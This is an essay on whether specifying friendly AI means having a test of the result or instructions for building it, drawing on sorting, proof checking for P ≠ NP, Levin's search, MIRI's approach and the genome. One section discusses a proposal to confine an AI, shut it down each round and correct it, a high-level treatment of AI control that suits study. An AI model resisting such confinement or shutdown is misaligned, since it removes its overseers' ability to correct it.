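# Specifying friendly AI: a test of the result, or instructions for building it?

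## What it can mean to specify something

Friendly AI is a highly capable AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humanity. Researchers now mostly call it aligned AI. Writers disagree over whether anyone has specified such an AI, or ever could. One person holds that we have specified it once we can say what would count as friendly AI, while another holds that we must first know how to make it.

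Each can point to a good precedent. Mathematicians could recognise a proof that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check), as *P vs. NP for Dummies* on Scott Aaronson's blog remarks, but nobody knows how to write one. Cells build an organism from a genome, even though nobody ever wrote down what the organism had to be like. So the two people may not disagree about AI, and may only mean different things by "specify". Those meanings are easier to distinguish in an example simpler than an AI.

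### Two readings of "friendly"

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" for actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world. The term meant a set of outward behaviours that a human would roughly call friendly, and it implied no particular internal solution, such as copying the human instincts for friendship. In a later paper he also used it for an AI "created with specified motivations".

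These readings do not describe the same set of AIs. If makers choose an AI's motives badly, it may do great harm with exactly the motives they gave it. An AI whose motives nobody chose might still do good, through luck or because people control it closely.

The LessWrong post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (on that forum, to taboo a word is to avoid it and say what you mean instead) complains about this and gives two more definitions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote of AI systems "designed to be of low risk". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function". A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the AI acts to make that number as high as it can.

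Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that anyone who could design a friendly oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could most likely also design a friendly AI that needs no such confinement. This does not follow if "friendly" has the broad meaning of low risk, because the confinement may be what makes the oracle low risk. It follows much better if "friendly" has the narrow meaning of having a safe utility function. The post's author worried that people could slide between the two meanings instead of arguing that choosing a utility function is the right approach.

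That worry seems right, and it matters for specification. Someone who asks for a stable and desirable utility function has already specified part of a design, while someone who asks for good effects has specified only a result. The narrower reading does have a practical advantage, because motives are inside the machine, where an inspection might find them. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Still, the good-effects reading is the better starting point, because a person can accept it without accepting any particular design.

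### Sorting a list

Someone who wants the list 7, 3, 9, 3 sorted could write down three different things, each with some claim to be a specification.

- A *definition* is a statement that fixes which things qualify, whether or not anyone can tell if a given thing does. Here: the output is in order and has the same items as the input.
- A *verifier* is a procedure that takes a candidate and answers whether it meets the definition. Here: a short program that compares each item of the output with its neighbour, then counts how often each value occurs in the input and in the output.
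- A *construction recipe* is a set of instructions which, when followed, produce the thing. Here: a sorting algorithm.

In symbols, if the input is a list *a* and the output is a list *b*, both of length *n*, the definition requires that *b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1, and that every value occur in *b* exactly as often as in *a*. The list 3, 3, 7, 9 qualifies. The list 3, 7, 9 is in order but fails because it is missing a 3.

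Quicksort is one recipe. Pick an item, put everything smaller before it and everything else after it, then do the same to each of the two parts until no part has more than one item. A clerk could carry out these steps correctly without knowing what they were for.

Someone who has the verifier but no recipe can still *search*, generating candidates until the verifier accepts one. This works well enough with four items. But twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 77 years to go through them all. Quicksort needs at most 190 comparisons for the same list. The verifier therefore does provide a kind of method, but beyond toy cases it is useless unless the search is much cleverer than trying everything.

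A definition can also come without a verifier. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both ultimately want the fewest accidents. They could agree that a perfectly friendly traffic controller is one that minimises accidents. That definition would determine which controllers qualify, but they would still need facts about accidents to find out whether those controllers send cars to the left or to the right.

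A clear definition also doesn't guarantee that anything meets it. A commenter under *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* gave the example of the halting problem, the task of writing one program that can determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. Someone could know exactly what such a program should take in and give out, yet be unable to write it because no such program can exist. The commenter thought it conceivable that someone will one day prove friendly AI impossible too.

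### What, not how

Software engineers have a rule that a specification should state what a system should do and leave out how it should do it. They count needless detail about the implementation as a mistake. Quicksort, merge sort and insertion sort all meet the definition of sorting, so an engineer who wrote quicksort's steps into the specification would exclude the other two for no reason that the customer cares about. The implementers decide how the system will work later, in stages, until they have something a computer can run.

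By this usage, someone who asks only what would count as a friendly AI is using "specify" correctly, and someone who demands a method for building one is asking for an implementation. However, engineers can call a program correct only with respect to a given specification, and they cannot prove that the specification captures what people wanted. Writing a requirement in a formal language can also take as much work as writing the program.

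The sorting example also needs care because it is an unusually easy case. In *What is a proof?*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, McCarthy (2009) distinguished two kinds of specification that he thought both critics and defenders of program verification had confused. An input-output specification relates what goes into a program to what comes out, and people can verify it from the programming language and the properties of the functions involved. A performance specification concerns how a program operates in the world, so verifying it requires facts about the world, some of which, he noted, may be social. Sorting needs only an input-output specification, while "good for humanity, on the whole" is clearly a performance specification.

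An October 2009 argument on the SL4 mailing list illustrates the rule for friendly AI. A programmer who signed as Luke had posted a to-do list that amounts to a definition, then verifiers, then a search: compile the design requirements, write automated tests for friendliness and for intelligence, and build and revise prototypes until one passes. In *Re: to-do list for strong, nice AI*, Mahoney (2009) objected that the plan fails at its first step, because a definition of friendly AI would run to about 10¹⁷ bits. He took friendliness to mean, roughly, doing what people want, with conflicts resolved as an ideal market without secrets would resolve them. The definition must then describe what 10¹⁰ people want, and therefore what they know, and he estimated that each person has 10⁷ bits of knowledge that nobody else shares.

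Luke replied, as the rule would suggest, that programmers often need only the bits that represent an object's interface, the part other programs deal with, and not those that represent the object itself. This is a fair reply to the number, since a one-line definition of a sorted list covers infinitely many lists. Mahoney admitted that his one-sentence version was "cheating", because it pointed to human brains instead of describing what they contain. Pointing is legitimate in a definition, but it helps a verifier much less. To answer yes or no about a particular AI, a verifier must somehow get at what people want, and a sentence that merely refers to their brains does not supply that information.

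Some of the confusion comes from mixing up the name of a recipe with the name of a result. One commenter on *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* argued that knowing what "quicksort" means is knowing how to quicksort, so anyone who knew in enough detail what "Friendly AI" means would already have its source code. Another replied that "Friendly AI" corresponds to what we want from quicksort, not to quicksort itself. A third asked whether P = NP would follow if understanding and verifying a solution made it equally easy to produce one. The first commenter then said he had not claimed that an algorithm can be specified just by what it must achieve.

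The second commenter has the stronger argument, at least if "friendly AI" means a set of outward behaviours, as it did in 2001. The term is then like "sorting". If someone uses it to mean one particular architecture with one particular kind of utility function, it is closer to "quicksort", and the claim about source code becomes nearly true.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

*Design, Implement and Verify*, another LessWrong post, treats friendliness as a predicate, a function that takes a system as input and returns true or false. A verifier is a procedure meant to compute this function. It is *sound* if it never accepts a system that fails the definition of friendliness, and *complete* if it never rejects one that meets it.

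Suppose the sorting program's author forgets to count the items and checks only their order. The verifier accepts an empty list as the sorted version of 7, 3, 9, 3, so it is unsound. Suppose instead that the author requires each item to be strictly smaller than the next. The verifier rejects 3, 3, 7, 9, which is a correct answer, so it is incomplete. Neither property is useful on its own, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

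Soundness and completeness are both relative to the written definition. If the customer had written only "the output is in order", the verifier that accepts the empty list would be sound and complete, but the customer would still be unhappy. The fault would lie in what researchers might call the specification gap, the difference between what the written test accepts and what its authors wanted.

How hard a candidate is to check also depends on what it is. The program described above checks one output at a time, which is easy. Verifying that a sorting algorithm is right for every possible list is harder, because a million correct outputs leave infinitely many inputs untried. This usually requires a proof about the algorithm. The predicate in *Design, Implement and Verify* takes a whole AI as its input, so a friendly AI is comparable to the algorithm rather than the list, and a record of good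 behaviour is comparable to the million correct outputs.

A verifier does not have to answer every time. In the discussion of *Design, Implement and Verify*, a commenter wrote that no verifier can check every possible program after the fact without ever erring in either direction, and then considered a weaker requirement, under which the verifier may occasionally say "I don't know". For friendly AI, that would often be acceptable. Rejecting a friendly system wastes time and money, but accepting a powerful unfriendly one could be a mistake that nobody can correct. Soundness therefore matters more here than completeness, as long as the verifier eventually accepts something.

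### Asking an AI to solve friendly AI

These distinctions help explain a LessWrong thread called *Could you tell me what's wrong with this?*, posted after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came out. Its first poster proposed letting an AI solve the problem of friendly AI. The AI would have roughly the intellect of a human genius, limited computing power and little access to its own source code. After a few years at most, its makers would shut it down, look at what had worked, and start a new version with the necessary changes and a report on the previous version's efforts. After enough rounds, they would have a solution. The proposer meant this as a backup in case general AI was clearly going to arrive before friendly AI. The proposer granted that programming a machine to have this goal would be a monumental task, but thought it would still be easier than solving friendly AI directly.

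A critic in the thread replied that if someone has worked out how to encode "solve friendly AI" concretely in the machine's utility function, there is no need to put the machine to sleep, and if the encoding contains a dangerous mistake, it is unclear how putting it to sleep would make it safer. The second point is too hasty. The proposer answered that each round would show where the AI had gone wrong, and a machine that its makers can stop and correct is surely worth something even if its goal is faulty. The critic later objected that restrictions make it more likely that a less careful competitor reaches superintelligence first. That may well be true, but it is an argument about competition, not specification.

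The critic's main claim was that encoding "solve friendly AI" is essentially the same problem as encoding friendly AI. The critic argued that a friendly AI creates improved successors to itself, so its description already includes "solve friendly AI".

This reason does not support the claim. If the description of a friendly AI contains "solve friendly AI" as a part, then encoding the part is no harder than encoding the whole. The proposer could accept that, having said that it was easier. The critic needs to show instead that someone who has encoded "solve friendly AI" has thereby done most of what it takes to have a friendly AI. There is a decent argument for this, though the critic did not spell it out. A machine that works on the problem alone for years needs a way to tell better candidates from worse ones. Its goal must therefore contain a definition of friendliness that it can apply,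 which makes the definition a verifier as well. Once people have that, only the search remains, which the machine is there to do.

The proposer drew much the same conclusion, that if you know the definition of a friendly AI and can instruct a computer to design one, you have basically made one. The critic agreed and added that the most likely route was a very indirect kind of specification, based on learning from humans.

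The original plan and its critic need different kinds of specification. In the plan, people judge the AI's work after each round, so nobody has to write down beforehand what a right answer looks like, provided that the judges know one when they see it. The critic needs a definition exact enough for a machine to use between inspections. Neither asks for instructions for building friendly AI, because the machine is supposed to find those. If specifying friendly AI means knowing how to build it, the thread contains no specification.

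An exact definition is most of the work only if the designer is enormously better than blind search and pursues the definition as its makers intended. For twenty numbers, blind search would still take 77 years even with an exact definition and a fast verifier. The plan's own restrictions make it harder for the designer to be that much better than blind search. The proposer conceded that a machine limited to genius level would not solve the problem very quickly, since a few human geniuses were already struggling with it, but hoped that fewer biases and more accumulated expertise would make up the difference.

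The restrictions are also the easiest part to write down. *How much friendliness is enough* compared asking a confined AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis with asking it to carry out what humanity would want on reflection. In the discussion below it, a commenter agreed that "don't get out of your box" is probably easier to formalise, and suggested adding a time limit. A computing budget and a shutdown date are similarly easy to state. Nobody in either thread knew how to write the "solve friendly AI" clause.

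Near the end the proposer asked whether the limited AI could be told to *define* a friendly AI instead of encoding one. The candidates would then be definitions, and the AI's makers would have to tell a right one from a wrong one by reading it and trying it on cases where they are confident of the answer. They might manage this without being able to write the definition themselves, much as a customer can reject a bad contract without being able to draft a good one. But a definition can match their judgment in every case they try and still be wrong in a case they didn't think of.

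## A test without a method: the proof of P ≠ NP

People have come closest in mathematics to a definition that they don't need to try out case by case. A computer can check whether any candidate meets the definition of a proof that P ≠ NP, though nobody knows how to write a proof that would pass.

### What P and NP are

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps a computer needs to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*. They call a method efficient if the number of steps never exceeds some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or 5*n*³, and inefficient if that number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Roughly, P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient method can check.

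Aaronson compares multiplication with factoring in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. The method children learn at school multiplies two *n*-digit numbers in about *n*² steps. The fastest method he knew of for splitting an *n*-digit number into its prime factors takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps. Anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, so factoring is in NP, but that doesn't show whether it is in P.

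Every problem in P is also in NP, because anyone who can solve a problem quickly can also check an answer quickly. No one has proved whether the reverse is true. If it were, P would equal NP, and any problem whose answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. Aaronson compared this to a world where anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could compose one. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP.

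The 3-SAT problem makes the question more concrete. Given a formula such as "(*x* or *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or *z* or *w*)", usually with many more brackets, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Checking one choice takes a single pass through the formula, but 300 variables allow 2³⁰⁰ choices, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, so an efficient method for 3-SAT would give efficient methods for all of them.

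A proof that P ≠ NP must therefore show that no efficient method solves 3-SAT, including methods nobody has thought of. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) gave a deliberately silly example of a method for a related problem, finding a group of *k* points in a network that are all linked to one another. The method computes the network's eigenvalues (a list of numbers that summarise its links) and reports that the group exists if two of them, at prime-numbered positions in the list, differ by more than 1/*k*. This doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it, along with infinitely many other strange methods.

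A commenter replied that infinity can't be the real obstacle. The proof that no program solves the halting problem also rules out infinitely many programs, yet it is simple. Another commenter answered that it is much easier to show that no program will ever succeed than to show that none will succeed within polynomial time. The second commenter seems right about the source of the difficulty.

### Writing the test

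The test needs axioms, a formal statement of the theorem and a program that checks proofs. Mathematicians could use the standard axioms of set theory. They could state the theorem as the claim that there is no Turing machine *M* (a simple mathematical model of a computer) and no number *k* such that, for every 3-SAT formula of length *n*, *M* stops within *n*ᵏ + *k* steps and correctly determines whether the formula can be made true.

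A proof is then a finite list of lines. The checker can confirm, without any mathematical insight, that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and that the last line is the theorem.

Someone with this test has a definition and a verifier, but no method for finding a proof. They also don't know whether a proof exists, since P might equal NP, or P ≠ NP might be true but unprovable from the chosen axioms. *P vs. NP for Dummies* points out that someone who has tried many candidates without success has no general way to tell whether there is no proof or they haven't searched far enough.

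There are only finitely many proofs up to a fixed length, so checking them all would settle, at least in principle, whether any of them proves P ≠ NP. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. If the time grew only like *n* or *n*², he wrote, machines could replace the mental effort of mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. Aaronson noted that if we allow any polynomial in place of *n* or *n*², Gödel's question becomes the P versus NP problem.

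P versus NP is itself partly a question about tests and methods. If P = NP, anyone who can check proofs efficiently can also, in principle, efficiently find proofs that are not too long. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method finds them in every case.

### What free computing time would buy

If computing time were unlimited, trying every candidate would work for proofs as it does for short lists. Suppose proofs use 64 symbols and some proof of P ≠ NP is 10,000 symbols long, which is a few pages. A computer could generate every string of that length and run the checker on each. There are 64¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ such strings, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁶². At 10¹⁸ strings per second, this would take around 10¹⁸⁰⁴⁴ seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

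These are still complete instructions, and anyone who went on to longer and longer strings would eventually find a proof if there is one.

Leonid Levin found a much cleverer way to search. It goes through programs that might produce a solution, instead of the solutions themselves, and gives shorter programs more time. A program of *L* bits gets 2⁻ᴸ of the total time, so each extra bit halves its share. Levin later recalled that the idea came from work by Andrey Kolmogorov, who had used Turing's universal machine to define how much information an object contains.

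One version works in rounds. In round *k*, the computer runs each program of length *L* ≤ *k* from the start for 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps, including the time to check whatever the program prints. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so their shares of the round, 2⁻ᴸ for a program of length *L*, add up to at most 1, and round *k* takes at most 2ᵏ steps.

Suppose a program of length *L* finds a solution in *t* steps. It succeeds in the first round that gives it at least *t* steps, and the rounds up to and including that one take fewer than 4 × 2ᴸ × *t* steps in total. Ignoring the factor of 4, the search takes about 2ᴸ × *t* steps. Bacon derived the same result in *Searching for Bobby Fisher*, with the checking time written separately. A 20-bit program that needs a million steps would succeed within about 4 × 10¹² steps, or a little over an hour at a billion steps per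 second.

The factor 2ᴸ depends on the length of the program and not on the size of the problem. Sheffield (2023) therefore pointed out, in *the best algorithm ever*, that Levin's search factors numbers in polynomial time if any program does. More generally, Levin stated in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* that every search problem of this type has an algorithm with the best possible running time, up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of the input. If P = NP, people therefore already have a program that finds solutions to NP problems in polynomial time whenever solutions exist, although nobody could use it.

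Levin's search is impractical because its constant factor is about 2ᴸ, where *L* is the length in bits of the shortest suitable program. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. If such a program could find a proof of P ≠ NP in one second, Levin's search might need 10³⁰¹ seconds to find the same proof, which is far better than brute force but still hopeless. If the shortest suitable program simply contained the whole proof, *L* would be about 60,000 and the search would be no faster than brute force.

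The constant stays the same as problems get larger, but that doesn't help here, because there is only one theorem to prove and the constant accounts for nearly all the running time. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would perform about 2⁸⁵ in a year. If the right program needed a billion steps (about 2³⁰), the machine could only try programs of up to about 55 bits, or not quite seven characters. *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* (Trevisan, 2010) studies whether the running time could grow polynomially with program length instead of exponentially, both in this result of Levin's and in two others.

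### Is a method that nobody can run any use?

Some researchers would count even an impossibly slow method as progress. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2015), defended this view in *MIRI's Approach* on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mathematical research on making advanced AI safe.

His main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, supposedly a chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but he began by arguing that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before and no chess move follows necessarily from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could play perfect chess, given enough time, by following every possible line of play to its end. Deep Blue came forty-six years later, but builders of practical programs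 could use Shannon's ideas of a game tree and of searching back through it, while someone with only Poe's understanding wouldn't have known where to start.

MIRI therefore divided open problems in AI into those that people could solve with unlimited computing power, which lack only a practical method, and those that people couldn't solve even then. The argument is that if you can't say how you would program a computer the size of Jupiter to solve a problem, you are probably missing some important concept.

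By this standard, finding a proof of P ≠ NP is a problem of the first kind, while building a beneficial AI was a problem of the second kind in 2015. MIRI argued that researchers couldn't even say how to program the giant computer to make as much diamond as possible. Brute force could work if an indestructible box scored each answer, because the program would only have to predict which answers score well. But no such box measures the diamond in the world, so the program would have to identify diamond in its own model of the world, and keep doing so after the model changed from atoms to protons and electrons. In the terms of the sorting example, the giant computer supplies the search, but there is no verifier.

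I think this makes the standard more convincing when a problem fails it than when a problem passes. Failing suggests that something basic is missing. But the brute-force method for finding proofs has been available since at least 1956, and it seems to have contributed almost nothing to proving P ≠ NP. In chess, a shortened version of Shannon's search still plays reasonably well, because a program can stop in the middle of a game and estimate who is winning by counting the pieces. A proof checker, by contrast, rejects a near miss just as it rejects gibberish. It can check intermediate steps, but somebody has to think of them first.

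Commenters on MIRI's essay raised a different objection, that assuming unlimited computing power can mislead researchers. One of them, jacob_cannell, gave the example of simulating an infinite universe. A good program would compute only the parts that someone looks at, but a person who started by assuming unlimited computing power might never think of this. Kaj Sotala suspected that the diamond puzzle was partly an artefact of the same assumption. A machine with limited computing power would switch between coarse and detailed models of the world as needed, never having one true model, so the useful question is how to keep its concept of carbon connected across them.

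So8res answered that AI researchers in the 1970s could equally have said that exact solutions were impossible and settled for heaps of special rules. They would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a general mathematical treatment of uncertainty that replaced many of those rules. Jacob_cannell replied that Pearl's approach replaced the rules only in a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks replaced them in most others.

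Recent machine proofs give each side some support. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the AI models that find the proofs "fuzzy and statistical", and nobody built these models by speeding up Levin's search. The program that checks the proofs is exact and literal, and it rests on the kind of formal theory that MIRI wanted more of.

### How much work the test takes

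Fortnow warned in June 2026 that complexity theory is "very messy to formulate", so the test may be harder to write than it has looked so far. He had been unable to get an AI to fully prove, in the proof-checking language Lean, a fact that complexity theorists consider trivial. If an efficient program answers a yes-or-no question, another efficient program can answer the opposite question by running the first and swapping its answers. A formal proof of even this fact has to define the machine, its steps and its running time.

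Several commenters thought he was exaggerating. One saw no reason why complexity theory should be particularly hard to formalise, and another suggested building the definitions on circuits instead of Turing machines. Soon afterwards, in October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that there is some constant *c* > 0 for which every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with *n* variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This refutes the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial, so it doesn't settle P versus NP. The announcement came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which supported the commenters' view.

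A more lasting difficulty is making sure that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved.

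A mistake in the other direction would be worse. Suppose an author defined P as the problems that a computer can solve in about *n*² steps, instead of allowing any polynomial. "P ≠ NP" would then follow from theorems known since the 1960s. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but nobody would learn anything about the real question. Specification gaps can therefore occur even in a field where people can write completely precise specifications.

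Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, discussed the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI published in October 2026. He said that the real issue with Lean was whether the code states the intended theorem, not bugs in the language. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

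An expert can often spot such a mismatch quickly, but sometimes the statement is very long. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library of mathematics. By comparison, P ≠ NP should be fairly easy to state, since it requires only a model of a computer, a way to count steps and a definition of 3-SAT.

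### What AI systems had proved by late November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, so the imaginary proof of 10,000 symbols above was probably far too short to be a realistic target.

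A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

They ran several independent checkers on the proof, and Mint reported that two of these have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the verifiers also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the result, still requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

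Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published competing proofs about VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. It concerns the permanent, which for a two-by-two table of numbers is *ad* + *bc*. The more familiar determinant, *ad* − *bc*, has efficient shortcuts for large tables. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* described Anthropic's claim that no such shortcut exists for the permanent using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic published a Lean version, but acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked the proof. The result doesn't settle P versus NP.

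These results changed some experts' expectations in different ways. In June, Fortnow didn't expect people or machines to settle P versus NP in his lifetime. By November, in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) had "given up predicting" what AI would prove next, but he still believed that this problem needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reported Varun Kanade of Oxford's view that the VP versus VNP results might bring a solution closer, but that it would probably still need new approaches. Aaronson was more optimistic. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quoted him as feeling "for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off. They also reported rumours of unpublished results, but as of 28 November nobody had published a solution.

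A test without a method is worth more than it was in 2010. Someone with a formal statement and a checker can now give both to an AI system that searches far better than brute force, and this has been enough to solve some famous problems. The test still isn't a method, because nobody can say beforehand whether the search will succeed.

### Which is harder?

In a 2010 discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky guessed that proving P ≠ NP might be harder for unaided human minds than building friendly AI, though he said that he didn't know much about the field and merely wouldn't be too surprised if this were so. He reasoned that natural selection had produced a general intelligence by accident, so we know that such a thing can exist, but we have no comparable evidence that a proof of P ≠ NP exists. He emailed Aaronson for his opinion and reported that Aaronson thought proving P ≠ NP was easier, or likely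 to come first.

Another participant objected that our existence is very weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Only intelligent beings can ask the question, so anyone who asks it will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if it fails to almost everywhere else. The participant wrote that, for all we know, 10²⁰ evolutions in each of 10⁵⁰ universes might produce one general intelligence on average.

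Others replied that octopuses and ravens are also fairly clever, and that their ancestors separated from ours long ago. This is better evidence because we could have existed without them. But it only suggests that evolution can reach an octopus's level without extraordinary luck. The last step to general intelligence might still be very unlikely, and all these animals may have inherited similar nerve cells from a common ancestor.

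Yudkowsky's argument also has a simpler problem. Natural selection produced general intelligence, but the existence of people doesn't show that anyone can build a friendly AI, a much more capable machine that is reliably good for them. We can also know that something exists without knowing how to make it. He does identify a real advantage, since people who look for a proof of P ≠ NP may be looking for something that doesn't exist, but this is weak evidence about which task is harder.

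### Why proofs are unusually easy to test

A proof checker can be sound. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, is small, and programmers have rewritten it in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others. Lean has had a soundness bug, so it matters that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof have their own soundness proofs. The guarantee depends on the axioms being consistent and on the statement being the right one, but it covers every case, including cases nobody thought to try.

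Checkers are less reliable at giving an answer at all. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Until then the right answer was "I don't know", which only caused a delay.

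If the aim is to know whether the theorem is true, it also doesn't matter whether the search finds an ugly proof or an elegant one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and the proof in the paper. Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians do care about more than truth. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of his own proof, and others are trying to extract shorter explanations from it. But they can ask for explanations separately, after the checker has accepted a proof.

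Finally, a proof does nothing by itself, so a search can go through any number of wrong proofs and waste only computing time. The files that contain a proof can do harm, since they are programs. The mathematician behind Xena ran Anthropic's code in an isolated environment in case it deleted his files, and the groups that checked the Riemann proof used an export that could not run anything. Even a wrong proof that people have accepted is much easier to deal with than a wrongly accepted AI. Three of OpenAI's 722 papers, none of them with Lean code, contained a sign error, and a retraction was enough.

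## A method without a test: the genome

Cells can follow a genome and produce an animal, but nobody can read the genome of an unfamiliar species and tell whether the animal will be kind. If the genome resembled a dog's, a biologist might make a decent guess, but only because people already know how dogs behave. This is the reverse of the situation with P ≠ NP, where mathematicians could check a proof but don't know how to write one.

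A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, a long molecule with four kinds of chemical "letter". The book *how life works* describes the human genome as a string of three billion letters, and a more exact figure is 3.1 billion. Each letter takes 2 bits to store because there are four possibilities, so the whole genome comes to 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. That is small next to a modern AI model. The blogger Willison (2026) listed one model at 55.6 gigabytes and another at 807 gigabytes, roughly 70 and 1,000 times the size of the genome.

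### What reads the text

DNA does almost nothing on its own. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) call it an extraordinarily inert molecule. They explain that a fertilised egg also contains proteins that read the DNA, and packaging that exposes some stretches to those proteins and hides others. As the cells divide, they make new proteins that read DNA and rearrange the packaging, so a nerve cell and a skin cell read different parts of the same DNA.

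In one experiment, scientists put a carp's genome into a goldfish's egg. *How physiology solves the gene‐centric impasse* reports that the resulting fish did not have a carp's number of vertebrae, and concludes that the genome alone does not determine anatomy. However, Mitchell and Cheney point out that a mother's genome directs the making of her egg's contents, so goldfish DNA may have influenced the result a generation earlier. That only moves the problem back, since the mother also grew from an egg, and someone with just the 775 megabytes would have no egg to start from.

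A human also needs a womb and then an upbringing. *Genes in Development and Evolution* calls the social and ecological conditions a person grows up in "crucial". Conditions can matter a great deal even in simpler animals. In many ants and bees, the same genome can produce a worker or a queen, and in some reptiles temperature determines sex. Robert, in *Embryology, Epigenesis, and Evolution*, compares organisms to ready-to-assemble furniture, where the assembly may affect the outcome more than anything else.

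The clerk who carried out quicksort without knowing its purpose also had to be able to read the steps and compare two numbers, but almost any clerk could do that. The genome, however, needs a very particular reader, and part of what people want to know about a child depends on what happens after birth.

### Blueprint or recipe?

People who ask for a "blueprint" for friendly AI often mean instructions for building it. Biologists tend to use the word more strictly. Mayer (2011), in *Development is epigenetic*, explains that a blueprint represents every part of the product to scale, so a reader can tell, for example, that a window is 4 metres above the door and 2 metres to its left. DNA doesn't represent the body this way, with a gene for the left eye at a scaled distance from a gene for the right one. A recipe for raisin cake doesn't say where each raisin goes either, but a cook who follows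 it gets a cake with raisins throughout.

Mayer took the comparison from Richard Dawkins, who argued in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that genes are instructions for a process, not a description of the finished animal. The blog post *a human is messy receipe* (2017) quotes a later passage in which Dawkins explains how to tell the two apart. An engineer who has a car can reconstruct its blueprint, but a chef who tastes a rival's best dish can't reconstruct the recipe. Each part of the car corresponds to a part of the blueprint, but no single word of a recipe corresponds to a particular blob of soufflé.

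Mitchell and Cheney add that a blueprint doesn't usually contain instructions for building the object. A blueprint in this sense is closer to the definition in the sorting example than to a construction recipe. It specifies what the finished house must be like, and an inspector can check the house against it. Someone who complains that there is no blueprint for friendly AI could therefore mean that we lack a test of the result or that we lack instructions for building it.

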